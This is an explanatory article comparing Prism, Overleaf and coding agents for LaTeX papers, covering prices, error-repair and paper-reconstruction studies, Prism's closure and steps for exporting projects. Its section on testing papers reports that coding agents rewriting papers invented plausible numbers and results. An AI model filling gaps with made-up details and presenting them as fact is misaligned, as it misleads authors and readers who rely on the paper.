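Authors can get AI help with a LaTeX paper from Prism, Overleaf, or a coding agent such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI designed Prism around a model, while Overleaf is an older editor that has added AI tools. A coding agent needs no special editor because it works on an ordinary folder of LaTeX files, with Git keeping the history. Prism closes on January 1, 2027, so Overleaf and coding agents are better choices for a new paper. Comparing Prism with them still helps show whether scientists need AI inside their editor, which is the idea OpenAI was testing.

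### Overleaf's AI tools and prices

Overleaf (2026) announced on July 2 that every plan would include its AI tools at no extra cost. In its latest product survey, 81.6% of respondents used AI in their research or studies, and 60% used it for help with LaTeX.

The main tools differ in how much of the paper they use:

- Error Assist explains a compile error and suggests a fix. According to Overleaf's *AI features*, it sends out the error message, the relevant lines of code and the names of the project's files. Overleaf warns that it doesn't always know about an author's custom commands.
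- The AI Assistant is a chat panel that can use whatever project content it needs to answer a question. It can also query outside search engines.
- Citation Reviewer scans the paper for unsupported claims and suggests papers from Dimensions, a database of published research. References that the Assistant writes in an ordinary chat come from a language model, so the author has to check that they exist.

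Smaller tools turn a picture or description into an equation or table, paraphrase sentences, and draft titles and abstracts.

These were the individual plans in December 2026, from Overleaf's *Simple pricing for individuals and teams*:

| Plan | Price | People you can invite to a project | AI uses per day | AI Assistant | Version history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 1 | 5 | No | Last 24 hours |
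| Student | $13 a month or $98 a year | 10 | 5 | Yes | Full |
| Standard | $25 a month or $199 a year | 10 | 10 | Yes | Full |
| Pro | $45 a month or $399 a year | Unlimited | Unlimited within fair use | Yes | Full |

The paid plans add tracked changes and connections to Git, GitHub and Zotero. Five AI uses run out quickly, because each exchange with the Assistant and each accepted language suggestion counts as one. A student who accepts five suggestions can't ask the Assistant anything until the allowance resets.

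On Overleaf, only a project's owner has to pay. Invited co-authors get the full history, tracked changes and longer compile time on that project, though Overleaf doesn't say that they share the owner's AI allowance. Authors at a university may want to ask the library before buying a plan. An ordinary campus subscription has the free plan's AI allowance and no Assistant, while a new one called Commons AI gives everyone the same AI access as Pro.

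### A coding agent on a folder of files

With a coding agent, an editing session goes roughly like this:

1. The author installs LaTeX, puts the paper in a Git folder and commits the current version.
2. The author starts the agent in that folder and types a request, such as "Shorten the introduction to one page without dropping any claim."
3. The agent finds and opens the files it needs, edits them and compiles the paper. If that fails, it reads the log and tries again.
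4. The author reads the changes with `git diff --word-diff`, then commits them or discards them with `git restore .`.

Many authors type a whole paragraph as one line, so an ordinary Git diff shows the entire paragraph as changed even if the agent moved only one comma. The `--word-diff` option marks only the words that changed.

The folder can also hold the analysis code and the data. If a reviewer asks for a different cutoff, the agent can rerun the analysis, replace the figure and find the sentences that quote the old result. It could also delete a data file by mistake. OpenAI limits Codex with a sandbox, which controls where its commands can write and whether they can reach the internet. An approval policy sets when Codex needs the user's permission to act. OpenAI still receives the text Codex works on, because the model runs on OpenAI's servers.

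People can use Codex through a ChatGPT plan or with an API key. OpenAI's *Codex manual* recommends a key for automated work. With a key, they pay for each token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. Companies can buy Business seats.

| | Prism | Overleaf | Coding agent with Git |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | All project files | Varies by tool; the Assistant uses what it needs from the project | Any file in the folder, including code and data |
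| Running code | Yes, since Codex arrived in March 2026 | Not among its AI tools | Yes |
| Co-authoring | Live, with no limit on people | Live, with a limit that depends on the plan | By merging changes in Git |
| Version history | Yes, but may not restore everything; no Git | 24 hours on the free plan; full history and Git on paid plans | Every commit, on the author's computer |
| Choice of model | OpenAI's models only | Some choice for language suggestions | The author picks the agent and can switch |
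| Privacy | OpenAI may train on content unless the user opts out, and it keeps logs | No training without consent; some text goes to companies such as OpenAI | Files stay local, but the agent's provider receives what it reads |
| Cost | Free until it closes | $0 to $45 a month | LaTeX and Git are free; the agent needs a plan or API key |

People who move from Prism to Codex still need to opt out of training, because OpenAI may also train on what they send to Codex from personal accounts.

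Co-authoring often determines the choice of tool, because each author can choose an agent alone but the group has to agree on where to keep the paper. Git handles simultaneous work well if people edit different paragraphs. If two of them rewrite the same one, someone has to combine the versions by hand, which is hard for a co-author who has never used Git.

### Weil's comparison with software engineering

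OpenAI built Prism on an analogy. "In 2025, AI changed software development forever," OpenAI wrote in its launch post, and it expected a comparable shift in science in 2026. Kevin Weil gave the reasoning on Latent Space, whose title for the episode called Prism a "Cursor for Scientists", after a code editor with AI built in. His argument has three premises:

1. AI sped up software engineering in 2025 partly because engineers had it inside the tools they worked in.
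2. Writing a paper is enough like writing code that the same approach will work.
3. Time saved on writing papers will go back into science and speed it up.

Weil stated the first and third fairly directly, but he needed to assume the second. He didn't expect an editor to do everything, and OpenAI described easier day-to-day work as only one of several ways AI would speed up discovery.

### Whether the AI has to be in the editor

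Weil compared engineers who copied code back and forth between ChatGPT and their editor with engineers whose editor had AI built in. He said copying already made engineers faster, but "the real acceleration" came from building AI into the work. This is plausible, but the models also improved a lot in 2025, and he gave no figures to separate the two effects.

Coding has also moved away from the editor since then. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic changed a command in Claude Code so that it copies a conversation into a new background session, where the agent can continue while the user does something else. An engineer with several such sessions spends the day assigning tasks and reviewing results, and may rarely type code. Even Cursor now offers an agent that runs without its editor.

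OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company would invest in "a single agentic platform" and merge ChatGPT with Codex, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. Prism's features are supposed to move into the Codex app. Weil partly anticipated this on launch day, when he suggested that the LaTeX code might fade into the background as authors simply had a conversation with their paper.

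The model helped programmers, probably because it could open the files, run the program and see what happened. Both an editor and a terminal can give it that access.

Jain (2026), in *Bibby AI*, argues the opposite, that the assistant, editor and compiler should be a single system. He founded Bibby, a cloud LaTeX editor that competes with Overleaf. When its agent proposes a structural change, Bibby first applies the change to a hidden copy of the project and compiles it. If the compilation fails, Bibby repairs or rejects the change before the author sees it. Jain writes that such checks are impossible from outside the editor. That may be true of a browser extension, but a coding agent with a LaTeX installation can compile a paper without any editor.

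### Bibby's test of error repair

The only published comparison of error repair in Prism and Overleaf also comes from Bibby. An earlier paper, *Bibby AI* (Jain, Yadav and Karpathy, 2026), collected 500 LaTeX errors from an online help site, graduate students' manuscripts, and 50 conference papers with deliberately inserted mistakes. An editor got credit for detecting an error if it identified the error's type and location, and for fixing it if the document then compiled cleanly and had the right meaning.

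| Editor | Errors detected | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bibby | 91.4% | 83.7% |
| Prism | 78.3% | 64.1% |
| Overleaf | 61.2% | No automatic fix tested |

The paper's description of Prism is a bigger problem than the conflict of interest. Jain and colleagues describe Prism as GPT-4o given the compiler log and up to 50 lines of source, with fixes that the user has to apply by hand. But Prism launched with GPT-5.2, used the whole project as context and let users accept a fix with a click. The paper's reference for Prism is an OpenAI report from 2024, two years before Prism existed. The system they tested wasn't the Prism that OpenAI released, so the 64.1% shouldn't count against Prism.

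Overleaf's score is for the plain compiler log with the line highlighted. According to the paper, Overleaf has no AI of its own, although Jain's paper from July mentions an Overleaf add-on that explains TeX errors. So the table compares Bibby with an old model and with no AI.

The study also found that the log gave a misleading line number for 23% of the errors, a result that doesn't depend on the rival tools. An assistant that sees only the lines around the reported error will often miss the cause, which is a good reason to give it the whole project.

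### Whether LaTeX is a good format for models

LaTeX is enough like code that tools for programmers work on it with little change. This is the strongest support for Weil's analogy.

But LaTeX may be a bad kind of code for a model to work with. Liu and colleagues point out that LaTeX never builds an explicit outline of the document. It reads commands from top to bottom, and a command can change the meaning of everything after it. If an author leaves the last brace off a fraction, LaTeX keeps reading and may report the error at the end of the equation. LaTeX also allows many ways to write the same thing. For example, `\frac{1}{2}`, `\frac12` and `{1 \over 2}` all print one half.

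Their alternative, .tmu, stores a document as a tree in which every section, formula and citation is a separate branch. The fraction one half is written `(frac "1" "2")`, and there is essentially no other way to write it. A mistake affects only the branch it is on, and the rest of the document still displays.

Besides the merging task, they asked four models to answer 20 questions about a document's structure and to repair 20 broken samples. A wrong answer scored zero. A correct one scored

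$$\max\left(0,\; 5 - \left\lfloor \frac{T}{10{,}000} \right\rfloor\right)$$

where *T* is the number of tokens the model used and the half-brackets mean rounding down. A correct answer that took 32,000 tokens therefore scored 2, and one that took 50,000 scored nothing, the same as a wrong answer. This makes sense if you are paying for the tokens, but an author who mainly wants the right answer can't tell from the scores how often each format produced one.

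The models solved all the repair tasks in .tmu, usually with fewer than 10,000 tokens, while most of the samples took much more reasoning in LaTeX. Three of the four models also did better with .tmu on the structure questions. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 90 with LaTeX and 87 with .tmu. Part of the advantage came from section numbers, which a .tmu file stores but a model has to work out from LaTeX source.

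Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 formulas in each format. Its final training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was about 0.4 for .tmu, 43% lower than the 0.7 for LaTeX. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the loss is an average over all tokens. The many brackets and quotation marks in .tmu are easy to predict, so they lower the average even if the mathematics is no easier.

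They acknowledge that their samples were small and came mostly from one 120-page document. They also cite the Bibby study as evidence that an assistant needs a tree of the document as well as the compiler log, but the study is too weak to show this.

Few authors can switch formats, since arXiv and many journals expect LaTeX. But they can make LaTeX easier for a model by defining few custom commands and starting each sentence on a new line. LaTeX ignores single line breaks, so they don't change the PDF.

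### Whether anyone can test a paper

Weil's analogy is weaker when it comes to a paper's claims. If an agent introduces a bug while rewriting a sorting function, it can run the programmer's tests, see which ones fail, and fix the function before anyone looks at it. But if an agent rewriting a results section changes "12 of 40 patients relapsed" to "21 of 40", the paper still compiles and there is no failed test to reveal the error.

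Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, measured how often this kind of error happens. They summarized 51 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and 2026 in about 460 words each. They gave a coding agent each summary, along with the paper's figures, tables, section headings, bibliography file and any available code, and asked it to write the paper. Then they compared the result with the original.

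GPT-5.4 rated how well each section covered the important points on a scale of 1 to 5. It also listed the factual claims in the new paper and flagged those that contradicted the original. Claude Code then rechecked the flagged claims against the original's source files. The last column below counts only serious contradictions, such as wrong numbers, made-up results or a wrong description of the method.

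| Agent | Model | Presentation (1–5) | Serious errors per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 |

The agents received the LaTeX compiler's error messages and could correct their files, but they still made these errors. About 80% of Sonnet 4.6's errors were in the methods and experiments sections, which readers rely on to repeat the work.

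The error counts are probably too low. Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the flagged claims by hand and found that 96% were real errors, but they didn't look for errors the system had missed. The comparison between agents may also favor Codex with GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4 did the flagging and may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. However, it scored Claude Code higher for presentation.

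Many of the errors seem to come from missing information, which the agent apparently replaced with plausible details. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a longer summary of about 1,500 words for 12 of the papers, its serious errors fell from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper. An author who asks for a methods section should therefore first write down every setting and sample size, and tell the agent to leave a visible blank for anything it can't find.

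Citations are easier to check, because a program can test whether a citation key is in the bibliography file. Between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, keys missing from the bibliography fell from 3.5 per paper to 0.2, while serious factual errors fell only from 12.0 to 10.4. That fits the idea that agents improve fastest where a computer can check their work. Codex is a counterexample, since its factual errors fell by 70% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Newer models have replaced all four and probably make fewer errors.

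Authors can also make more of a paper testable. One way is to have the analysis script write its results to a small file, here called `numbers.tex`:

```
\newcommand{\nPatients}{40}
\newcommand{\nRelapsed}{12}
```

The main file loads it with `\input{numbers}`, and the results section uses the commands in place of the digits:

```
Of \nPatients{} patients, \nRelapsed{} relapsed.
```

An agent that polishes this sentence has no digits to mistype. When the analysis changes, the numbers update at the next compile. The agent could still replace "relapsed" with "recovered", so somebody has to read the sentence.

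### Whether faster writing speeds up science

In his July paper, Jain estimates that Bibby could save a researcher 7.6 hours a month compared with using separate tools. He lists five tasks, guesses how long each takes with and without Bibby, and multiplies the time saved by how often a researcher does the task. For instance, he assumes that debugging compile errors takes 20 minutes with separate tools and 5 with Bibby, and that a researcher does it six times a month. Jain based these figures on interviews with new users and hasn't yet checked them against real use.

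Even if this vendor's estimate is right, it is less than 5% of a 160-hour working month. In Google's survey, scientists who saved time with any kind of AI saved about seven hours a week, so most of the savings seem to come from using AI outside the LaTeX editor.

A third of the time Jain expects to save comes from searching for papers and writing a paragraph that cites them, which he estimates will take 6 minutes instead of 25. The paragraph in his example cites three papers. Nobody can read that many in 6 minutes, so some of the time saved is time the author should have spent reading.

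Weil's forecast for 2026 came true in mathematics because the models got better. The choice of program for typesetting the proofs would have made little difference.

### What rivals released in 2026

The big AI companies' later products for scientists were mostly aimed at research itself. Torres lists several from the summer of 2026:

- Anthropic launched Claude Science on June 30. In August it bundled it with Claude Code and connections to databases such as PubMed in a plan for up to 10,000 lead researchers at nonprofit institutions. Standard seats are free and premium seats cost $15 a month. Industry labs can't join.
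- OpenAI launched Rosalind Workbench on August 28. It is an environment for the life sciences inside ChatGPT, with a model specialized in biochemistry, genomics and chemistry. It can display molecules and align genetic sequences, and it attaches a record of where each result came from.
- Google released Co-Scientist in August.

None of them replaces Prism for someone who needs a place to write LaTeX with co-authors. Smaller developers have done more to meet that need, mostly by connecting coding agents to editors people already use.

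Lattice is a free app for Macs with Apple chips that shows the LaTeX source beside the PDF. It has no model of its own, so the user signs in to Claude Code, Codex or another agent, and Lattice shows the agent's edits as diffs that the user can undo. According to Lattice's *A workspace for your research*, the app also syncs with Overleaf in both directions as people type, so co-authors can stay in Overleaf. The project is an ordinary folder that works with Git. Companies need a separate license for one of the app's components.

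Ageaf runs Claude Code and Codex inside Overleaf. Other tools use MCP, a standard for connecting agents to other software. If a project has tracked changes on, the connector on Glama's *overleaf-mcp* page shows an agent's edits as suggestions that co-authors can accept or reject one by one. Otherwise, a co-author might open the file and find a section rewritten with no explanation. This connector works through the same channel as Overleaf's own web page, so a change to that page could break it. Another connector, described on Glama's *overleaf-claude-mcp* page, uses Git.

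Overleaf's promise not to train on the paper covers only Overleaf. With any of these tools, the agent's provider also receives the text and handles it under its own terms.

### Which design suits which author

Overleaf is the best choice for a group whose members mostly want to write, comment and see each other's changes. Two people can use it for free, though they should download copies regularly because the free plan's version history covers only 24 hours. A larger group needs one paid plan, held by the project's owner. The AI allowance isn't a good reason to choose one plan over another, since anyone who runs out can paste a paragraph into a chatbot.

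A student writing a thesis alone can start with the free plan. The main reasons to pay $98 a year for the Student plan are the full history and the Git connection, which matter more over three years of work than five questions a day to the Assistant.

A coding agent with Git is the best choice for authors whose results come from code, especially if they write alone or with people who already know Git. The agent can trace a number in the abstract back to the script that produced it, which an assistant that sees only the manuscript can't do. They need to read its changes carefully, because it can alter the analysis as well as the text.

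Many groups have one member who likes agents and several who don't. They can keep the paper in a paid Overleaf project, and the one member can work on a copy through Git:

```
git pull
git diff --word-diff
git commit -am "Shorten the introduction"
git push
```

The first command fetches the co-authors' latest edits, and the agent then makes its changes. The author reads those changes with the second command, and the last two save them and send them to Overleaf. If a co-author has edited the paper in the meantime, Git rejects the push until the author pulls again. Lattice syncs automatically on a recent Mac, but it is still wise to tell co-authors which section the agent is about to change.

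Prism suited small groups that wanted unlimited co-authors and a model with access to the whole paper without paying for either. No other single product here offers both for free. For two people, the closest free substitute is Overleaf's free plan with Lattice, if one of them has a suitable Mac and already pays for a coding agent.

A group whose confidentiality agreement rules out outside services can write in LaTeX on its own computers without a coding agent, or ask whether its institution runs the on-premises version of Overleaf on its own servers. If the group uses that version, it should check with the administrator that the AI features are off, because some send text to outside companies.

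## Why Prism is closing and how to move a project out

OpenAI began winding Prism down less than three months after releasing it. On April 17, 2026, Kevin Weil announced that he was leaving the company, as did Bill Peebles, who ran OpenAI's video project, Sora, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). OpenAI split OpenAI for Science among its other research teams and moved Prism and its staff to Codex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*. Prism's roughly ten staff members joined Thibault Sottiaux's Codex group, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Loses Three Senior Leaders as It Consolidates Projects Around Codex*, which also reports that OpenAI confirmed it was closing Prism.

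Users could easily have missed this. In July, three months after deciding to close Prism, OpenAI was still advertising it on its product page, with unlimited projects and no mention of an end. An August 24 copy of the launch post has no warning either. On November 4, 窓の杜 reported that Prism would close on January 1, 2027, and advised users to export projects they wanted to keep. Anyone who learned the closing date from that report had a little over eight weeks to move.

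### OpenAI's reasons and other explanations

OpenAI said it was breaking up the science group to bring its work closer to the teams that build models, products and infrastructure. That reason explains the reorganization better than it explains Prism's closure, because a team can keep its product when it changes departments. The closure makes more sense as part of a plan to combine OpenAI's separate apps, including Prism and the Atlas web browser, into one "super app".

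OpenAI's other decisions fit that plan. It had already added Codex to Prism in March. In the summer it merged Atlas into ChatGPT and gave Atlas users until August 9 to save their open tabs and important pages themselves. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* concludes that the company is supporting fewer stand-alone products and concentrating on Codex, ChatGPT Work and its Astra models.

Some commentators connect these cuts to money. eWeek notes that OpenAI is preparing for a possible stock listing by 2027. Three weeks before the Prism news, Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) argued that closing Sora removed copyright and safety risks ahead of a listing. That argument applies much less to Prism, because a LaTeX editor creates far less legal risk than a video generator.

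Axios also described growing pressure from Anthropic, whose coding tools had won over developers. This pressure is more directly relevant to Prism, because OpenAI moved the Prism team to the product that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Lack of revenue may also have mattered. Prism was free, the paid features OpenAI had promised apparently never arrived, and universities and companies couldn't buy it. But OpenAI probably cared more about having fewer products to maintain than about saving money, since ten salaries are a trivial expense for a company that reportedly plans to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030.

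OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people used Prism, how many papers they wrote in it, or what it cost to run, so outsiders can't tell whether low use contributed to the closure. At some point, usage rose fast enough to overwhelm the provider that saved people's projects, so there was some demand, but it's unclear how many people kept using Prism. Eighty days is a short trial for a tool whose users often spend a year on one paper.

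### What OpenAI will delete

OpenAI will delete Prism's data after the service closes. It is safest to assume this includes projects, comments, earlier versions and chats with the assistant. View-only links will presumably stop working too, so anyone who put one on a web page or in a job application should replace it with a PDF.

In spring 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the exported .zip file left out comments. The file is a copy of the current project, so it may not include earlier versions or chats either. Authors can copy unresolved comments into a text file, along with the sentence each one refers to, because a comment like "Is this still true?" is useless without that sentence. Prompts are worth keeping if a journal may ask for them.

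The author should also check that the exported bibliography file contains every work the paper cites. A Zotero library will stay in Zotero after its link to Prism ends, and the author can add later references by exporting them from there.

### Exporting a project

If co-authors keep typing in Prism after one of them has exported the paper, their changes will be missing from the new copy. So the group should first agree on a time to stop editing. One person then does the following:

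1. Compile the paper in Prism and save the PDF as `prism.pdf`. This is the reference copy for checking the move.
2. Copy the comments, and any chats or prompts worth keeping.
3. Click the project's name and choose Export. The download may take a few seconds to start while Prism connects to its server.
4. Open the .zip file and check that the text, images and bibliography file are there.
5. Repeat this for every other project, including old ones that only a co-author still opens.

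Waiting until December 31 to export a project is unwise because exporting depends on Prism's servers. Anyone who has trouble may also need OpenAI's support staff during the holidays.

OpenAI also has a guide for moving to Codex, according to 窓の杜, but a folder of LaTeX files works just as well in another editor.

### An example project

Suppose two biologists export a paper on plant growth and find these files:

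```
main.tex
supplement.tex
refs.bib
sections/results.tex
figures/growth.png
```

The main file loads the results section, and the results section loads the figure:

```
\includegraphics[width=8cm]{../figures/growth.png}
```

This path works in Prism, but in most other setups the two dots lead out of the project, so LaTeX can't find the image. The path has to become `figures/growth.png`.

A paper with 30 figures would need 30 such edits. The author can avoid them by listing both locations once, before `\begin{document}` in the main file:

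```
\graphicspath{{figures/}{../figures/}}
```

Each figure then needs only its file name, such as `growth.png`. A search-and-replace can remove the old folder names. The paper should compile in both places, so an author can test the change in Prism before leaving.

The author also needs to know which compiler Prism used. The properties of `prism.pdf`, which most PDF readers can display, usually include a field called "Producer". In that field, "pdfTeX" means pdfLaTeX, "LuaTeX" means LuaLaTeX, and "xdvipdfmx" usually means XeLaTeX.

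### Moving it to Overleaf

For authors who want to keep writing together in a browser, OpenAI's import instructions work almost in reverse:

1. On Overleaf's project page, choose New Project, then Upload Project, and select the .zip file.
2. In the project's settings, choose `main.tex` as the main document and set the compiler.
3. Compile the paper. In this example, the log reports that it can't find `../figures/growth.png`.
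4. Correct the path and compile again.
5. Download the PDF and compare it with `prism.pdf`.
6. Invite the co-author, who should now edit only this copy.

The second step matters here because `supplement.tex` is also a complete document. If Overleaf picks it as the main file, the project may compile without errors but produce the supplement instead of the paper.

Overleaf's free plan is enough for the two biologists, but a third author would require a paid one.

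### Moving it to a local folder with Git

This route needs Git and a LaTeX installation, such as TeX Live. On a Mac or Linux computer, with the export in the current folder as `growth.zip`, the author runs:

```
unzip growth.zip -d growth
cd growth
git init
git add -A
git commit -m "Export from Prism"
latexmk -pdf -interaction=nonstopmode main.tex
```

If the archive contains an extra folder, the author should move into it before running `git init`. The commit comes before the first compile so that Git records exactly what came out of Prism. The last command runs LaTeX and BibTeX as many times as the paper needs. The `nonstopmode` option makes LaTeX continue after an error instead of waiting for input. For a LuaLaTeX paper, the author should use `-lualatex` instead of `-pdf`, and for a XeLaTeX paper, `-xelatex`.

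The compile fails on the same image path as in Overleaf. The author can correct it by hand or start Codex in the folder with a request like this:

> Make main.tex compile. Change only file paths, package loading and build settings. Do not change any sentence, number, equation or citation, and do not remove anything to get rid of an error. List every change you make.

The author then runs `git diff --word-diff`. For this project, the diff should show only one changed path. If it also shows new wording in the results, the author can discard the changes and ask again.

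Once the paper compiles, `git commit -am "Fix image path"` saves the repair. To share the project, the author can push it to a private repository on GitHub or the university's Git server. Until then, the only working copy is on one laptop, with the .zip file as a backup.

### Common faults after a move

The image path is only one of several things that can go wrong:

| What the author sees | Likely cause | What to do |
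|---|---|---|
| An error that an image file was not found, or an empty box where the figure should be | The path starts from a different folder | Write the path from the main file's folder |
| An error that a file ending in `.sty` was not found | A LaTeX package is missing | Install the package, or add the file to the project if the group wrote it |
| The wrong document in the PDF | Two files contain `\documentclass` | Select the right main file |
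| An error about a missing `\begin{document}` | The compiler started from a section file | Select the main file |
| An error that the `fontspec` package requires XeTeX or LuaTeX | The new setup uses pdfLaTeX | Change the compiler |
| "[?]" in place of citations | BibTeX didn't run, or the bibliography file is missing or has another name | Check the file name in `\bibliography`, then compile with `latexmk` |

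Missing packages are more likely on a laptop than on Overleaf, because some people install a small version of TeX Live to save disk space. People who used TeX Live's own installer can add a missing package with a command such as `tlmgr install siunitx`. Those who installed LaTeX through a Linux distribution usually have to get packages from the distribution instead.

Vanished citations are easy to overlook, because LaTeX treats them as a warning and still produces a PDF. The log names each missing key:

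```
LaTeX Warning: Citation `walters2023' on page 2 undefined
```

If every citation is missing, the problem is probably the bibliography file or a skipped BibTeX run. If only one is missing, the same "[?]" may already be in `prism.pdf`, in which case the move didn't cause it.

### Comparing the PDFs

A paper can compile after the move even if parts of it are missing or wrong. The author should compare the PDFs from before and after the move, checking the number of pages, the figures, the last equation number and the length of the reference list. A different version of TeX Live may move a line break or push a figure to the next page, which is harmless in a draft.

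Small changes in the text are hard to see this way. The free program `pdftotext` can extract the words from both files, and Git can compare them:

```
pdftotext prism.pdf old.txt
pdftotext main.pdf new.txt
git diff --no-index --word-diff old.txt new.txt
```

The author first has to copy `prism.pdf` into the folder. Words hyphenated at the end of a line and page numbers that have moved may show up as differences. A missing sentence stands out as a long block of removed text. The comparison can't show whether a plot has changed, so the author still has to check the figures by eye.

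The old PDF and the original .zip file are worth keeping until the paper is published, because nobody will be able to check earlier drafts in Prism after January 1.

### What OpenAI offers scientists now

OpenAI's main offer to scientists is free ChatGPT. On July 29, 2026, it announced a program for 100,000 academics in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). By August 10, it had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats, and it held a lottery for the first 10,000.

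On November 16, in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers and announced 50,000 new grants, awarded first-come, first-served. Applications opened on November 23. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, so this round can reach at most 150,000 people. Earlier applications averaged about five seats each, so a larger lab may now have to choose which members get a seat.

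The conditions are stricter than Prism's. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must be faculty members or postdocs who have published in an eligible field in the past three years. The fields are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, and physics. Economists and PhD students can't apply, though a PhD student may be able to get a seat as an eligible recipient's collaborator.

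The three ChatGPT Plus seats last up to 12 months and all end on the same date, so a collaborator who joins in month ten gets two months. Recipients activate the offer on a checkout page, and OpenAI advises them to check the amount due before confirming.

The program's default terms are better for unpublished work than Prism's were. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on the data, whereas Prism users had to opt out. OpenAI may still study how participants use ChatGPT and publish the results in aggregate.

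Universities can also buy ChatGPT Edu, and researchers can apply for API credits through the Researcher Access Program, according to R&D World. In November, OpenAI started a science blog with new findings and practical advice from researchers.

None of these offers includes a shared LaTeX editor. A grant may help with the local route, since people can use Codex through a ChatGPT plan, but OpenAI warns that the features in the researchers' workspace can differ from those of ordinary Plus. A lab that gets a grant should check that Codex works in that workspace before planning to use it for a paper.
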